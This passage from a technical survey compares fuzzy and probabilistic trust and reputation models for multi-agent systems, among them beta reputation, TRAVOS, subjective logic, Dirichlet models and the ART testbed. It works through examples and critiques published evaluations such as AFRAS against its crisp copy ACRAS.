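The type-2 system caught many more malicious peers than the type-1 version, with almost no loss of precision, but it still missed about a third of those that cheated at random. The type-1 version was worse than eBay's simple score at both finding malicious peers and keeping them from winning auctions, so fuzzy sets and hundreds of rules did not help by themselves.

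Part of the type-2 system's advantage may come from tuning. Acampora and colleagues adjusted its membership functions with security experts so that it would outperform existing systems, and they describe no similar adjustment of the type-1 version. A fairer comparison would tune both versions equally and then test them on new kinds of fraud.

The EigenTrust result mostly reflects an unsuitable cut-off. Acampora and colleagues counted a peer as malicious if its score was below $1/N$, the average score in a network of $N$ peers. When a few busy traders have very high scores, most honest peers fall below this average. In the largest data set, the reported figures imply that the cut-off flagged more than 90% of all peers. Removing so many honest bidders probably also helped the remaining malicious ones win auctions.

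The system used far fewer messages than EigenTrust, on average 56 per peer compared with 3,584 in the smallest data set. This is because it contacted only trading partners, while EigenTrust recalculated every peer's reputation after each transaction. Fuzzy logic does not explain the difference. The type-1 version uses the same messages as the type-2 version.

Crisp parts of a fuzzy system can also behave in ways the designers didn't intend. Acampora and colleagues keep a witness's credibility separate from its reputation as a trader, which improves on FuzzyTrust. They wanted credibility to be harder to gain than to lose, so they set the largest gain at 0.05 and the largest loss at 0.2. But the loss is 0.2 times the fourth power of the current credibility. A new witness starts at 0.5, where a perfectly accurate opinion raises its credibility by 0.05 and an inaccurate one lowers it by only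 about 0.01. Losses exceed gains only above a credibility of roughly 0.6.

### Rule-based systems since 2025

Fuzzy rules now also process the output of language models. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) uses Mamdani inference to help decide which research papers belong in a review. Nine rules combine a similarity score with a margin to give "accept", "maybe" or "reject". For instance, a medium score leads to "accept" if the margin is large and "maybe" if it is small. The rules are easy to inspect, but they apply to documents rather than to the agents that supply them.

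*Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* (2025) applies fuzzy rules to trust between people, using a formal logic instead of defuzzification. If Alice trusts Bob to degree 0.8 and Bob trusts Carol to degree 0.7, Alice trusts Carol to degree $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. Another rule keeps each degree the same over time unless an event changes it. Alice has no information about David, so her trust in him is 0. The logic records distrust separately, so this 0 need not mean she distrusts him.

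Several recent designs for groups of AI agents also judge trust by more than one factor, but without fuzzy rules. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) evaluates messages between language-model agents. In one of the methods it tests, a language model gives each message separate ratings for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias and language quality. Fuzzy rules could combine such ratings, for example by rejecting any message with low accuracy, however fluent it is, though a crisp minimum score for accuracy would also reject those messages.

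*TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a list of numbers instead of a single reputation, so an agent can have a good reputation for one kind of task and a poor one for another. The system can then compare a user's request directly with these lists. This avoids the loss of detail that Castelfranchi and Falcone criticised, although it separates trust by topic rather than by cause.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) comes closest to a rule-based system. It describes a shared knowledge base in which an agent's reputation determines how much its vote counts and which actions it may perform. The system sorts agents into tiers by reputation score and by the number of interactions behind that score, which limits the influence of newcomers. When an agent is inactive, its score stays the same but the supporting evidence counts for less, which distinguishes a well-supported reputation from an outdated one.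 The tiers have sharp boundaries, and fuzzy boundaries would make little difference to permissions because an action is either allowed or not.

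## How fuzzy and probabilistic trust models differ

A probabilistic trust model treats a seller's past orders as a sample of its behaviour and estimates how likely the next order is to go well. Fuzzy models often start from the same orders and ratings, so we can compare the two by running both on the same records.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

The standard example is the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail presented in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). Suppose that every order either succeeds or fails, and that a seller succeeds at some fixed but unknown rate $p$. Before the first order, the buyer treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, Bayes' rule turns this flat line into a curve called a beta distribution, whose mean is the seller's score:

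$$
f(p) = \frac{p^r(1-p)^s}{\int_0^1 q^r(1-q)^s\,dq}, \qquad E(p) = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.
$$

A seller with no history scores 0.5. One success raises the score to 0.67, and eight successes with two failures give 0.75. The formula works as if the buyer had already seen one success and one failure, and this imaginary evidence matters less as real orders accumulate. The width of the curve shows how uncertain the buyer is about the seller's success rate. Its standard deviation is 0.12 after eight successes and two failures, but only 0.04 after eighty successes and twenty failures.

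Jøsang and Ismail's standard probabilistic model also accepts graded judgements. An order rated 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds to both counts, 0.8 to $r$ and 0.2 to $s$. In fuzzy terms, 0.8 and 0.2 are the order's degrees of membership in two overlapping labels, "good" and "bad". As in FuzzyTrust, an expensive order can add more in total than a cheap one.

To give old orders less weight, the buyer multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new order. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the counts never add up to more than 10, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ never to more than 2. The factor 0.5 gives the latest order about half the total weight, much like AFRAS at its steadiest. After a long series of perfect orders, AFRAS stores a perfect reputation, but the beta score with $\lambda = 0.5$ gets no higher than $(2+1)/(2+2) = 0.75$, which suits a record that retains only two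 orders' worth of evidence.

### Discounting inaccurate witnesses

Witnesses can send their counts, which the buyer adds to its own. This is correct if the witnesses are honest, judge orders by the same standard, and report separate experiences. But without some protection, a liar could outweigh everyone else by reporting a million failures.

Jøsang and Ismail weight each report by the witness's record as an adviser. If the witness has given $r_w$ good and $s_w$ bad pieces of advice, its report of $r$ successes counts as

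$$
r' = \frac{2\,r_w\,r}{(s_w+2)(r+s+2)+2\,r_w},
$$

and its report of $s$ failures shrinks in the same proportion. For example, a witness with eight good pieces of advice and no bad ones reports 80 successes and 20 failures. The buyer counts this as 5.8 successes and 1.5 failures. However many orders this witness claims, its report can never count as more than eight. A witness with no record counts for nothing.

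Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) developed TRAVOS, a more detailed method for agents that form temporary alliances. A TRAVOS agent records each dealing as a success or a failure and uses the mean of the beta distribution as its level of trust. Its confidence is the share of the area under the curve that lies within a chosen distance of the mean, and it consults witnesses only when its confidence is too low.

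The agent judges a report by checking what happened after similar reports from the same witness. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals. Suppose a witness reports eight successes and two failures, which gives a mean of 0.75, in the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The witness has made ten earlier reports in that interval, and the agent's own dealings succeeded after seven of them. The beta curve for seven successes and three failures has 54% of its area between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent rates the report's accuracy at 0.54.

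It then takes the flat distribution, which represents no information, and moves its mean and standard deviation 54% of the way towards those of the report. This is equivalent to 2.1 successes and 0.8 failures. If the witness had claimed 800 successes and 200 failures, the same steps would give 6.0 and 2.6. A witness therefore gains little by exaggerating unless it has an almost perfect record.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 20 witnesses. They compared it with an extension of the beta system that discards reports far from the majority's. Whenever some witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the beta extension, and it improved as the agent learned which witnesses to ignore. The beta extension was slightly more accurate when all the witnesses made random errors and the agent had little experience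 of them. When all 20 lied, both methods did worse than an agent that always answered 0.5.

Because the intervals have sharp edges, a witness can be rated inaccurate for a small error. Suppose two intervals meet at 0.8, and a witness honestly reports 0.79 for providers whose true rate is 0.81. As evidence accumulates, the curve of outcomes settles just above 0.8, outside the interval that contains the reports, and the witness's estimated accuracy falls towards 0 although its error is only 0.02. Overlapping intervals, like those of fuzzy labels, would avoid this.

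TRAVOS also gives less weight to a consistently biased witness instead of correcting its reports. *Reputation assessment*, a 2018 review by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, describes two later probabilistic systems, BLADE and HABIT, that learn how each witness rates and translate its reports accordingly.

### Scarce and conflicting evidence

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, describes the state of the evidence with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Jøsang and Ismail give a direct translation from the beta counts:

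$$
b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.
$$

Subjective logic represents trust as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Courier R, which nobody has ever used, gets $(0, 0, 1)$, while Courier Q, after 50 punctual deliveries and 50 late ones, gets about $(0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$. The beta mean is 0.5 for both. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001) warns against confusing subjective logic with fuzzy logic, which applies definite degrees to vague statements. In subjective logic, the probability itself is uncertain.

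Yonghong Wang and Munindar Singh wanted a measure that also reflects conflict in the evidence. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, define certainty by how far the beta curve differs from the flat line:

$$
c(r,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |f(p) - 1|\,dp.
$$

The table applies both measures to five records.

| Successes and failures | Beta mean | Uncertainty $u$ | Wang and Singh's certainty $c$ |
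|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The uncertainty $u$ depends only on the number of orders, while $c$ also falls as the record becomes more mixed. That fall makes sense if the buyer wants to know how precisely it has measured the success rate, because ten outcomes of the same kind rule out more possible rates than ten mixed ones. A buyer that stores $r$ and $s$ can calculate either measure. The width of an AFRAS trapezoid, however, combines the effects of scarce evidence and erratic behaviour, and the buyer can't separate them afterwards.

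*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) uses certainty to decide how much a wrong report should reduce trust in a witness. Suppose two witnesses criticize a seller that turns out to be excellent, one reporting a single bad order and the other a hundred. The first report has a certainty of 0.25, so trust in that witness falls only a little. The paper gives the second report a certainty of 0.99, although its formula yields about 0.95. The method also adjusts how fast the buyer forgets old orders, a setting that designers usually choose by hand.

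The case for possibility theory is strongest when evidence is scarce, because it needs no prior. The beta system's prior can be useful, though. Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, suggest starting newcomers at the community's average. If that average is 0.9, a newcomer starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5. But a cheat that returns under a new name also starts at 0.9.

Fading old evidence can also lower a beta score. If the buyer's counts of 8 and 2 fade to 2 and 0.5 while a seller is inactive, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.67, even though the seller has done nothing wrong. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), the design for a shared knowledge base mentioned earlier, keeps the score and reduces only the evidence behind it. A beta system can do the same if it reports the observed share of successes, which is 0.8 before and after the fading, together with its certainty.

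### Steady and erratic sellers

Suppose a steady seller has completed ten orders, each rated 0.8, and an erratic seller has also completed ten, eight rated 1 and two rated 0. Both sets of ratings add up to $r = 8$ and $s = 2$, so the beta system cannot distinguish the sellers. It gives them the same beta curve, and therefore the same mean score of 0.75.

A set of labels can. If 0.8 counts as "good", 1 as "excellent" and 0 as "very bad", the steady seller has ten good orders, while the erratic one has eight excellent and two very bad. But a probabilistic model can use the same labels. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution from two kinds of outcome to any number. Jøsang and Haller use it to estimate the probability of each label $i$ as

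$$
S_i = \frac{R_i + C a_i}{C + \sum_j R_j},
$$

where $R_i$ is the number of orders with that label, $a_i$ is its probability before any evidence, and $C$ sets how strongly that prior counts. With five labels, equal priors of 0.2 and their usual choice of $C = 2$, the result is as follows.

| Label | Steady seller | Erratic seller |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Bad | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.03 |
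| Good | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Excellent | 0.03 | 0.70 |

Whether a model can distinguish steady from erratic service therefore depends on how much detail it keeps, not on whether it uses fuzzy sets or probability. A single trapezoidal fuzzy set would do worse here than the Dirichlet distribution, because it can't represent the gap between the erratic seller's excellent and terrible orders. Reducing the Dirichlet result to one number can also lose the distinction.

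Using more labels can make the estimated probabilities respond more slowly to ratings. Jøsang and Haller point out that if the buyer had 100 labels and set $C = 100$ to make every set of probabilities equally likely at the start, a hundred ratings with the same label would raise that label's probability to only about one half. They keep $C$ at 2 for this reason.

The Dirichlet model also treats the labels as unrelated, so a "good" order makes "excellent" no more likely than "very bad". If "good" ends sharply at 0.85, ratings of 0.84 and 0.86 go into different categories. Fuzzy labels handle such borderline ratings better. If the five labels are overlapping triangles that peak at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a rating of 0.8 belongs to "good" with degree 0.8 and to "excellent" with degree 0.2, and the buyer can add these amounts to the two counts. Such a model uses each theory for the task it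 suits best, with fuzzy sets describing each outcome and probability predicting the next one.

### Intervals and possibility distributions

In *Evaluating Trustworthiness from Past Performances*, Ben-Naim and Prade look for an intermediate approach. They expect an agent to have few grades, which makes purely statistical methods less attractive.

Ben-Naim and Prade's first method summarises past grades as an interval. It starts with the range from the lowest grade to the highest, then narrows it. If the mean lies above the middle of the range, the method raises the lower end until the middle matches the mean. It repeats this calculation without the highest grades and keeps the largest increase. It adjusts the upper end in the same way. They prove that the resulting interval has several sensible properties. For example, evenly spread grades keep their full range, and adding better grades never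 lowers either end.

To turn this summary into a forecast, they add a margin that shrinks as the number of grades $n$ grows. A summary from $l$ to $h$ becomes

$$
\left[\frac{n\,l}{n+1},\ \frac{n\,h+1}{n+1}\right].
$$

One grade of 0.5 gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.75, and three such grades give 0.375 to 0.625. For the steady seller, the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.82. For the erratic seller, the summary runs from 0.6 to 1 and the forecast from 0.55 to 1. The extra width distinguishes the two sellers, but the interval leaves out the grade of 0 that the erratic seller received on a fifth of its orders. Ben-Naim and Prade say future grades should "essentially" fall inside the interval. A buyer that can't tolerate a complete failure would find it too optimistic.

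Their second method converts the frequencies of past grades into a possibility distribution $\pi$. The most frequent class of grades has possibility 1, and every other class gets the total frequency of all classes that are no more frequent than itself. (This assumes that no two classes are equally frequent.) Trust is the certainty that the next grade will be good, and distrust is the possibility that it will be bad:

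$$
T = \min_x \max\big(\text{Good}(x),\, 1-\pi(x)\big), \qquad D = \max_x \min\big(\text{Bad}(x),\, \pi(x)\big).
$$

In the fuzzy model, "good" and "bad" are fuzzy sets of grades. With four classes on each side of 0.5, a grade of 0.8 is good to degree 0.75. The steady seller then has a trust of 0.75 and a distrust of 0, while the erratic seller has a trust of 0.8 and a distrust of 0.2. The buyer can see the erratic seller's risk in the distrust value, but still needs a rule for weighing that seller's slightly higher trust against its higher distrust.

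This method uses only the relative frequencies of the grades, not the number of grades. One perfect order gives a trust of 1 and a distrust of 0, just as a thousand would. A method meant for small amounts of data needs to allow for ignorance, for example with the margin that Ben-Naim and Prade add to their intervals.

### Trust as predictability

Sierra and Debenham (2005), in *An Information-Based model for Trust*, start from the difference between the contract an agent signs and what it later observes. For each signed contract, the buyer keeps a probability distribution over the possible results. Their basic idea is that trust is high when this distribution has low entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the result is. For $n$ possible results with probabilities $p_i$, this gives

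$$
T = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}.
$$

If the buyer uses the five labels above and takes the observed frequencies as probabilities, the steady seller has a trust of 1 and the erratic one has 0.69.

A seller that always disappoints in the same way is just as predictable as one that always delivers. Sierra and Debenham therefore count only the results the buyer prefers to what was agreed, and state that a consistently disappointing seller gets a trust value of 0. Their printed formula gives 1 instead, because all the results it counts have probability 0. Another version of their measure compares the seller's likely results with those the buyer would want, so it does not rely on predictability alone.

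Without new orders, the distribution gradually returns to equal probabilities. Sierra and Debenham compare this with a customer who stops visiting a butcher and becomes less sure of the quality. Once the probabilities are equal, the basic measure gives a trust of 0, the same as for a butcher the customer knows to be completely erratic. The measure therefore loses the distinction between ignorance and unpredictability, which the beta counts preserve.

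The model also uses each experience to update expectations about similar ones. After a disappointing purchase of lamb chops, the customer lowers its expectations of the butcher's chicken too, in line with how similar the two purchases are. Agents can state their preferences as fuzzy membership functions, so the model combines fuzzy preferences with probabilistic forecasts. *The examination of an information-based approach to trust* (Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2008) describes a later trial of a version of the model in a simulated test domain for trust models.

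Sierra and Debenham also doubt that agents should calculate expected utility. They consider the calculation futile when information is unreliable and becomes outdated, and would instead have the agent determine which action its observations support. Their warning against false precision is fair, but an agent still has to decide how much risk to accept, which depends on the value of success and failure.

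### From a number to a decision

Suppose that hiring a seller gains the buyer 10 if the job succeeds and loses 40 if it fails. If the probability of success is $p$, the average gain is

$$
10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40,
$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. A seller with a beta score of 0.75 would lose the buyer 2.5 per job on average. If the loss rose to 90, the same calculation would move the limit to 0.9.

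A membership of 0.8 in "trustworthy" isn't enough to decide whether to hire a seller, because it need not reflect how often the seller's jobs fail. The designer needs a further rule, such as "hire if membership exceeds 0.7", and has to reconsider it whenever the gain or loss changes. The buyer could instead check how often sellers with a membership near 0.8 have succeeded. It should hire if 90% of their jobs went well, but not if only 70% did. The buyer then uses membership to estimate the probability of success, and bases its decision on that probability.

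To decide whether to hire a seller, a buyer needs the probability that the job will succeed, which can differ from the probability that the seller is trustworthy. Suppose the seller is trustworthy with probability 0.8, and trustworthy sellers succeed on 95% of jobs and others on 30%. The chance of success is then $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.82$, which only just justifies hiring.

The Dirichlet model's extra detail changes the buyer's decision if "good" and "excellent" both count as success. The model gives the steady seller a 0.90 chance of success and the erratic one 0.73, so the buyer should hire the steady seller, for an average gain of 5, and reject the erratic one. With the beta score of 0.75, the buyer would reject both. But if the value of a job rises evenly from −40 at a rating of 0 to 10 at a rating of 1, only the average rating matters. The two sellers are then equally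 valuable, and the beta score is enough to judge them.

Expected values also help a buyer decide whether to try an unknown seller. A stranger's score of 0.5 means an average loss of 15 on the first job, but the buyer may learn that the seller is worth keeping. Suppose one job revealed the seller's exact success rate, and all rates were equally likely beforehand. The chance to keep good sellers would then be worth an average of 1 per later job, so the buyer would need at least 15 later jobs to recover the first loss. A fuzzy degree of trust offers no comparable way to calculate whether a trial is worthwhile.

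The case for fuzzy rules is stronger when the owner can't put figures on success and failure. Few people know whether a late birthday present is four times as bad as a punctual one is good, so asking for exact utilities might only produce invented numbers. An owner may still be able to say, "If the present is important, use only a very reliable seller." The agent can act on this rule, and a designer can adjust it after seeing the agent's choices.

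### Checking and learning from experience

A probability is easy to check in principle. If an agent gives jobs a 0.8 chance of success, about 80% of them should succeed. If only 60% do, the agent is too optimistic and can correct its forecasts. A degree of membership has no such test by itself. AFRAS can still measure its errors by comparing its prediction of the buyer's next rating with the actual rating. A fuzzy verdict on a finished order, such as "rather late", requires no forecast, and the right test is whether the owner would use those words.

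A forecast that matches a seller's overall success rate can still be wrong for every job. For example, a seller might succeed on 80% of its jobs by always succeeding on cheap ones and always failing on expensive ones. A forecast of 0.8 would then be too low for the cheap jobs and too high for the expensive ones. Teacy and colleagues recommend keeping separate records for different obligations, and fuzzy models need the same separation.

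Probabilistic models have a standard way to learn, since each outcome updates the counts and Bayes' rule determines the result. They can also use what they learn about other sellers to judge newcomers. Taylor and colleagues describe a method that predicts a stranger's trustworthiness from visible traits, such as the organisation it belongs to, and uses the prediction to shift the beta distribution. The shift matters less as the buyer gains its own experience.

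Fuzzy methods can learn too. The review also describes a fuzzy decision tree that generalises traits when there are few examples. A buyer that knows only sellers in China can apply what it learned to "Asia" to form a first estimate of a seller in Japan, though the estimate is only as good as the assumption that location matters. A designer who fits membership functions and rules to data must choose what to optimise. If the aim is to forecast success, the fitted system performs the same task as a probabilistic model.

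### Explaining trust to users

Readable explanations are a main attraction of fuzzy rules. "The seller is fairly reliable but often late" is easier to understand than a beta distribution with counts of 8 and 2. However, a system can produce such sentences without using fuzzy sets to calculate trust.

In *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020) generated verbal explanations for TRAVOS and for FIRE, a model that averages ratings from several sources. Their method looks for the smallest set of advantages that accounts for a ranking. In one example, provider B's weighted advantage over provider D is 0.12 for quality and 0.06 for cost, while D's advantage for timeliness is 0.11. B's advantage in quality alone outweighs D's in timeliness, so the explanation is that B has the better reputation "mainly due to quality".

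In a study with 30 people, participants who read these explanations judged the providers just as well as those who saw detailed scores, but they preferred the scores. The scores appeared in a table and the explanations as text, so the layout may have influenced this preference. The result is still some evidence that users don't always prefer words to numbers.

Words can also describe how much evidence an agent has. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) combines nine labels for likelihood, from "absolutely not" to "absolutely", with five for confidence, from "no confidence" to "total confidence". An agent could call a seller's success "likely" with "low confidence" after a few orders and "likely" with "high confidence" after many. Fuzzy boundaries between the labels would let the description change gradually. The agent should keep the original counts for its own calculations, because it can't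 recover them from the words.

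## Whether fuzzy representation improves agents' decisions

A researcher can test whether fuzzy sets help an agent choose by comparing what two agents earn in the same market when they differ only in how they store trust. Most published comparisons also change something else. AFRAS gave recent ratings more weight than SPORAS did, P2PRep and EigenTrust collect opinions through different protocols, and FuzzyTrust queried fewer raters than EigenTrust. Any of these differences could produce an advantage even without fuzzy sets.

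### What a fair test needs

Aref and Tran, in *Using Fuzzy Logic and Q-Learning for Trust Modeling in Multi-agent Systems*, compared a fuzzy model with the averaging model FIRE. An agent using the fuzzy model learns a trust value from its past dealings and passes it through 27 fuzzy rules. It also stops using a provider for a while after a bad result, asks providers to bid for each job, and uses another 27 rules to choose among them. In simulations with 100 buyers and 10 providers, agents using either model earned similar amounts as long as the providers behaved consistently. When providers changed their behaviour, left or joined, agents using the fuzzy model earned more.

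Aref and Tran credit the fuzzy rules and the way their agent picks among untried providers. But the agent also suspends a provider after one bad result, which would speed up its reaction with or without fuzzy rules. It also uses providers' bids, which FIRE does not, and honest providers in the simulation bid exactly the value they will deliver. Comparing the agent with a crisp formula that uses the same suspensions and bids would show what the fuzzy rules contribute.

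A fair test also needs a measure of success on which a useless method, such as one that always gives the same trust value, would score badly. In *Fuzzy Approach for the Evaluation of Trust and Reputation of Services*, Ludwig, Pulimi and Hnativ used 27 fuzzy rules to combine an agent's own experience, witness reports and references from other users. They biased the witness reports by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured how far the overall trust value moved. It moved 0.771 times as far as a plain mean of the three sources, and they concluded that the fuzzy method resisted deception better.

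Like Liu and colleagues, however, they compared each method only with its own earlier output, so a program that gave every provider a trust of 0 would have had no error. The plain mean can also match the fuzzy result if it gives witnesses less weight. Its output changes in proportion to that weight, so reducing the weight from 0.333 to 0.257 would cut its error to 0.771 of the original.

Even a sound measure can mislead if it mixes the quality of an agent's estimates with the quality of its decisions. In *Decision making matters*, Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013) tested five trust models, including the beta reputation system, TRAVOS and EigenTrust, with two rules for choosing a partner. One rule always picked the most trusted provider, while the other picked at random, with better chances for more trusted providers. With the middle settings, a model by Yu, Singh and Sycara earned the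 most under the first rule and EigenTrust under the second. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.2, so a model's success under one rule barely predicted its success under the other.

The beta system, for example, ranked providers very accurately under random choice but earned little, because its trust values clustered around 0.5 and good providers were hardly more likely to be chosen than bad ones. Jelenc and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same experiences and reports, and scoring its estimates separately from any decisions.

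None of the five models used fuzzy sets, but one result is relevant to fuzzy labels. A model by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes describes providers with four words that have sharp boundaries, and its accuracy levelled off at about 0.86. In the middle setting, it treated every provider with a quality from 0.50 up to 0.75 as equally good. Either fuzzy labels or an ordinary number would preserve the order of providers within such a band.

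### The ART testbed

Trust models had multiplied without a shared benchmark. Fullam, Klos and colleagues tried to provide one in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*. In their simulated market, agents appraise paintings for clients. Each painting belongs to an artistic era, and every agent knows some eras better than others.

In the 2006 competition, clients paid 100 for each appraisal. An agent could spend money on its own appraisal, buy another agent's opinion for 10, or pay 1 for a reputation report on a third agent. Sellers could lie or make little effort. Agents with more accurate appraisals got more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end won.

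AFRAS came 12th of 17, with an average balance of 92,796. The winner, an agent called IAM from the Southampton group that developed TRAVOS, averaged 132,321. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, explain how it worked. They started from the formula that the testbed itself used to generate errors. If a painting is worth $v$, the standard deviation of an opinion's error is

$$
\sigma = \left(s + \frac{0.5}{C}\right) v,
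$$

where $C$ is the money the appraiser spends and $s$ runs from 0.1 for an expert in that era to 1 for a novice. IAM used Bayes' rule to estimate each seller's $s$ and $C$ from the errors in its earlier opinions. It then gave every opinion a weight inversely proportional to its estimated variance, $\sigma^2$.

For example, suppose IAM spends 4 on its own appraisal in an era where its $s$ is 0.5, and a seller with an $s$ of 0.2 also spends 4. The standard deviation of the error is 62.5% of the painting's value for IAM and 32.5% for the seller. The best weights are 0.21 for IAM's opinion and 0.79 for the seller's, which reduce the combined error to 29%, lower than either alone. An agent could not calculate these weights from a fuzzy degree of trust in the seller unless it also knew how trust relates to error.

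IAM bought no reputation reports. With only five agents in a game, it could quickly test every seller itself. The reports were also hard to interpret, because the rules required a number between 0 and 1 but did not define its meaning. Teacy and colleagues give the example of one agent that reports variances and another that reports standard deviations, where a variance of 10 implies much more reliable opinions than a standard deviation of 10.

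The other four finalists spent at most about 1% of their costs on reputation reports. One of them bought no opinions either, and the runner-up bought few. The competition was therefore a poor test of how well a model combines witnesses' reports, which is a large part of what AFRAS does. IAM's victory also does not show that probability is better than fuzzy sets in general, because its designers knew the exact form of the errors, which a trust model for real sellers would have to learn or assume.

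Southampton won again in 2007. The university reported a winning margin of 50%, up from 30% the year before, and Teacy suggested that larger games had given its agent more chances to find reliable sellers.

### AFRAS against its crisp copy

The closest thing to a fair test of fuzzy representation came after AFRAS did poorly in the competition, when Carbo and Molina-Lopez built ACRAS, the crisp copy mentioned earlier. ACRAS stores a single number wherever AFRAS stores a fuzzy set.

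Each agent then played ten-round games against the leading agents of the 2007 competition. To make reputation reports more useful, Carbo and Molina-Lopez used ten eras, started each agent with 5 paintings instead of 20, and raised the price of an opinion from 10 to 50. AFRAS earned 2,812 on average (standard deviation 772), 4% more than ACRAS, which earned 2,704 (standard deviation 801).

The text and formulas give 50 games for each agent, so the standard error of the difference is

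$$
\sqrt{\frac{772^2}{50} + \frac{801^2}{50}} \approx 157.
$$

The measured difference is about 0.7 standard errors, which chance alone would often produce. Carbo and Molina-Lopez required a difference of 2.58 standard errors, or 406, before calling it real.

But a test this noisy could easily have missed a useful benefit. The caption of the results table also gives the number of games as 20 instead of 50, which would make the test even weaker. The table below shows both cases, 20 games and 50.

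| | 50 games each | 20 games each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 157 | 249 |
| 95% interval for the true benefit of fuzzy sets | −201 to 416 | −380 to 595 |
| True benefit that the test would detect four times out of five | 538 | 851 |

With 50 games, the test could reliably detect a benefit only if fuzzy sets raised earnings by about 20% or more. If the true benefit were the measured 108, detecting it as reliably would take about 1,250 games with each agent. Matched pairs of games, in which both agents get the same paintings and face opponents with the same expertise, could reduce this number because luck would affect both agents similarly.

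The result makes a very large benefit unlikely. The upper end of the 95% interval, 416, is only 15% of the copy's earnings. AFRAS was much further than that behind the best agents. In one sample game, it finished last with 2,503, while IAM earned 6,523.

Besides representation, the two agents also differed in how they decide how many agents to ask for opinions. Both calculate a new number from each round's results. ACRAS averages this number with its previous one. AFRAS draws a triangle from 0 to the number of agents, with its peak at the new number. It then takes the union of this triangle with all the earlier ones and uses the union's centre of area as the number of agents to ask.

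In a game with ten agents, suppose the suggested numbers in four successive rounds are 8, 2, 2 and 2:

| Round | Suggested number | AFRAS | ACRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.75 |

AFRAS stays at 5 because adding the same triangle to a union twice doesn't change the union. In ACRAS, the crisp copy, the 8 gradually loses its influence. At 50 per opinion, ACRAS would spend about 110 less on each painting in the fourth round, which is as much as the average gap in earnings between the two agents over a whole game. The difference in earnings therefore reflects both fuzzy trust and a different memory for spending decisions. A cleaner comparison would keep the same rule for how many opinions to buy and change only the stored reputations.

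### How much strategy mattered

Carbo and Molina-Lopez distinguish a trust model, which estimates how good other agents are, from a trust strategy, which determines how to act on those estimates. AFRAS was originally only a model, so they had to add a strategy for the competition. Their agent always asked every other agent for reputation reports, and in the first round it bought opinions from all but the one that seemed worst.

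At the new price, this led to heavy losses. In a game with eight sellers, seven opinions would cost 350 for a painting that earned 100, assuming the client's fee had not changed. An agent that buys from almost everyone gains little from more accurate trust values, since their main use is in deciding whom to avoid.

A second set of games tested whether AFRAS had lost because of its dealings as a seller, so neither AFRAS nor IAM sold opinions. They played alongside four agents that sold very accurate opinions and four that sold very poor ones, and all eight reported reputations honestly. IAM earned 2,392 on average and AFRAS 1,636, a gap of about seven standard errors.

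Carbo and Molina-Lopez say that the relative gap was 28%, slightly less than the 30% in the competition, and conclude that AFRAS's model and strategy both contributed to it. But the earnings they report put the gap at 32% of IAM's total, so removing sales did not narrow it. The test also did not isolate the trust model, because each agent still used its own rules for buying opinions and for spending on its own appraisals. Running IAM's buying strategy with AFRAS's reputations, and AFRAS's strategy with IAM's estimates, would separate the effects of model and strategy much better.

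Strategy explains the result of the comparison with ACRAS less well, since the two agents' strategies were nearly the same. It could still have hidden a benefit, because more accurate reputations would hardly change AFRAS's earnings if its strategy made little use of them. Scoring the two agents' predictions directly, as Jelenc and colleagues recommend, would have revealed any such gain in accuracy.

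### Fuzzy sets in a market of single numbers

The other defence of AFRAS is that it assumes agents send each other fuzzy sets, while ART allowed them to send only single numbers. AFRAS turned each number into a thin triangular fuzzy set, but the number contained no information about the sender's uncertainty.

Besides removing information, this handicap may have exaggerated surprise. AFRAS measures surprise by overlap, and two thin triangles at 0.70 and 0.73 may not overlap at all. If the stored reputation has also become narrow, a near miss then counts as a complete surprise. ACRAS, the crisp copy, would make a finer distinction in this situation because it would register a difference of only 0.03.

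Some evidence suggests that richer messages can help. Nardin, Muller and colleagues (AAMAS *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies*, 2009) extended the ART testbed so that agents could describe reputations in a shared vocabulary instead of a single number. Each game had ten honest agents and one liar. They measured how low a reputation the honest agents gave the liar after 100 rounds, averaged over ten games.

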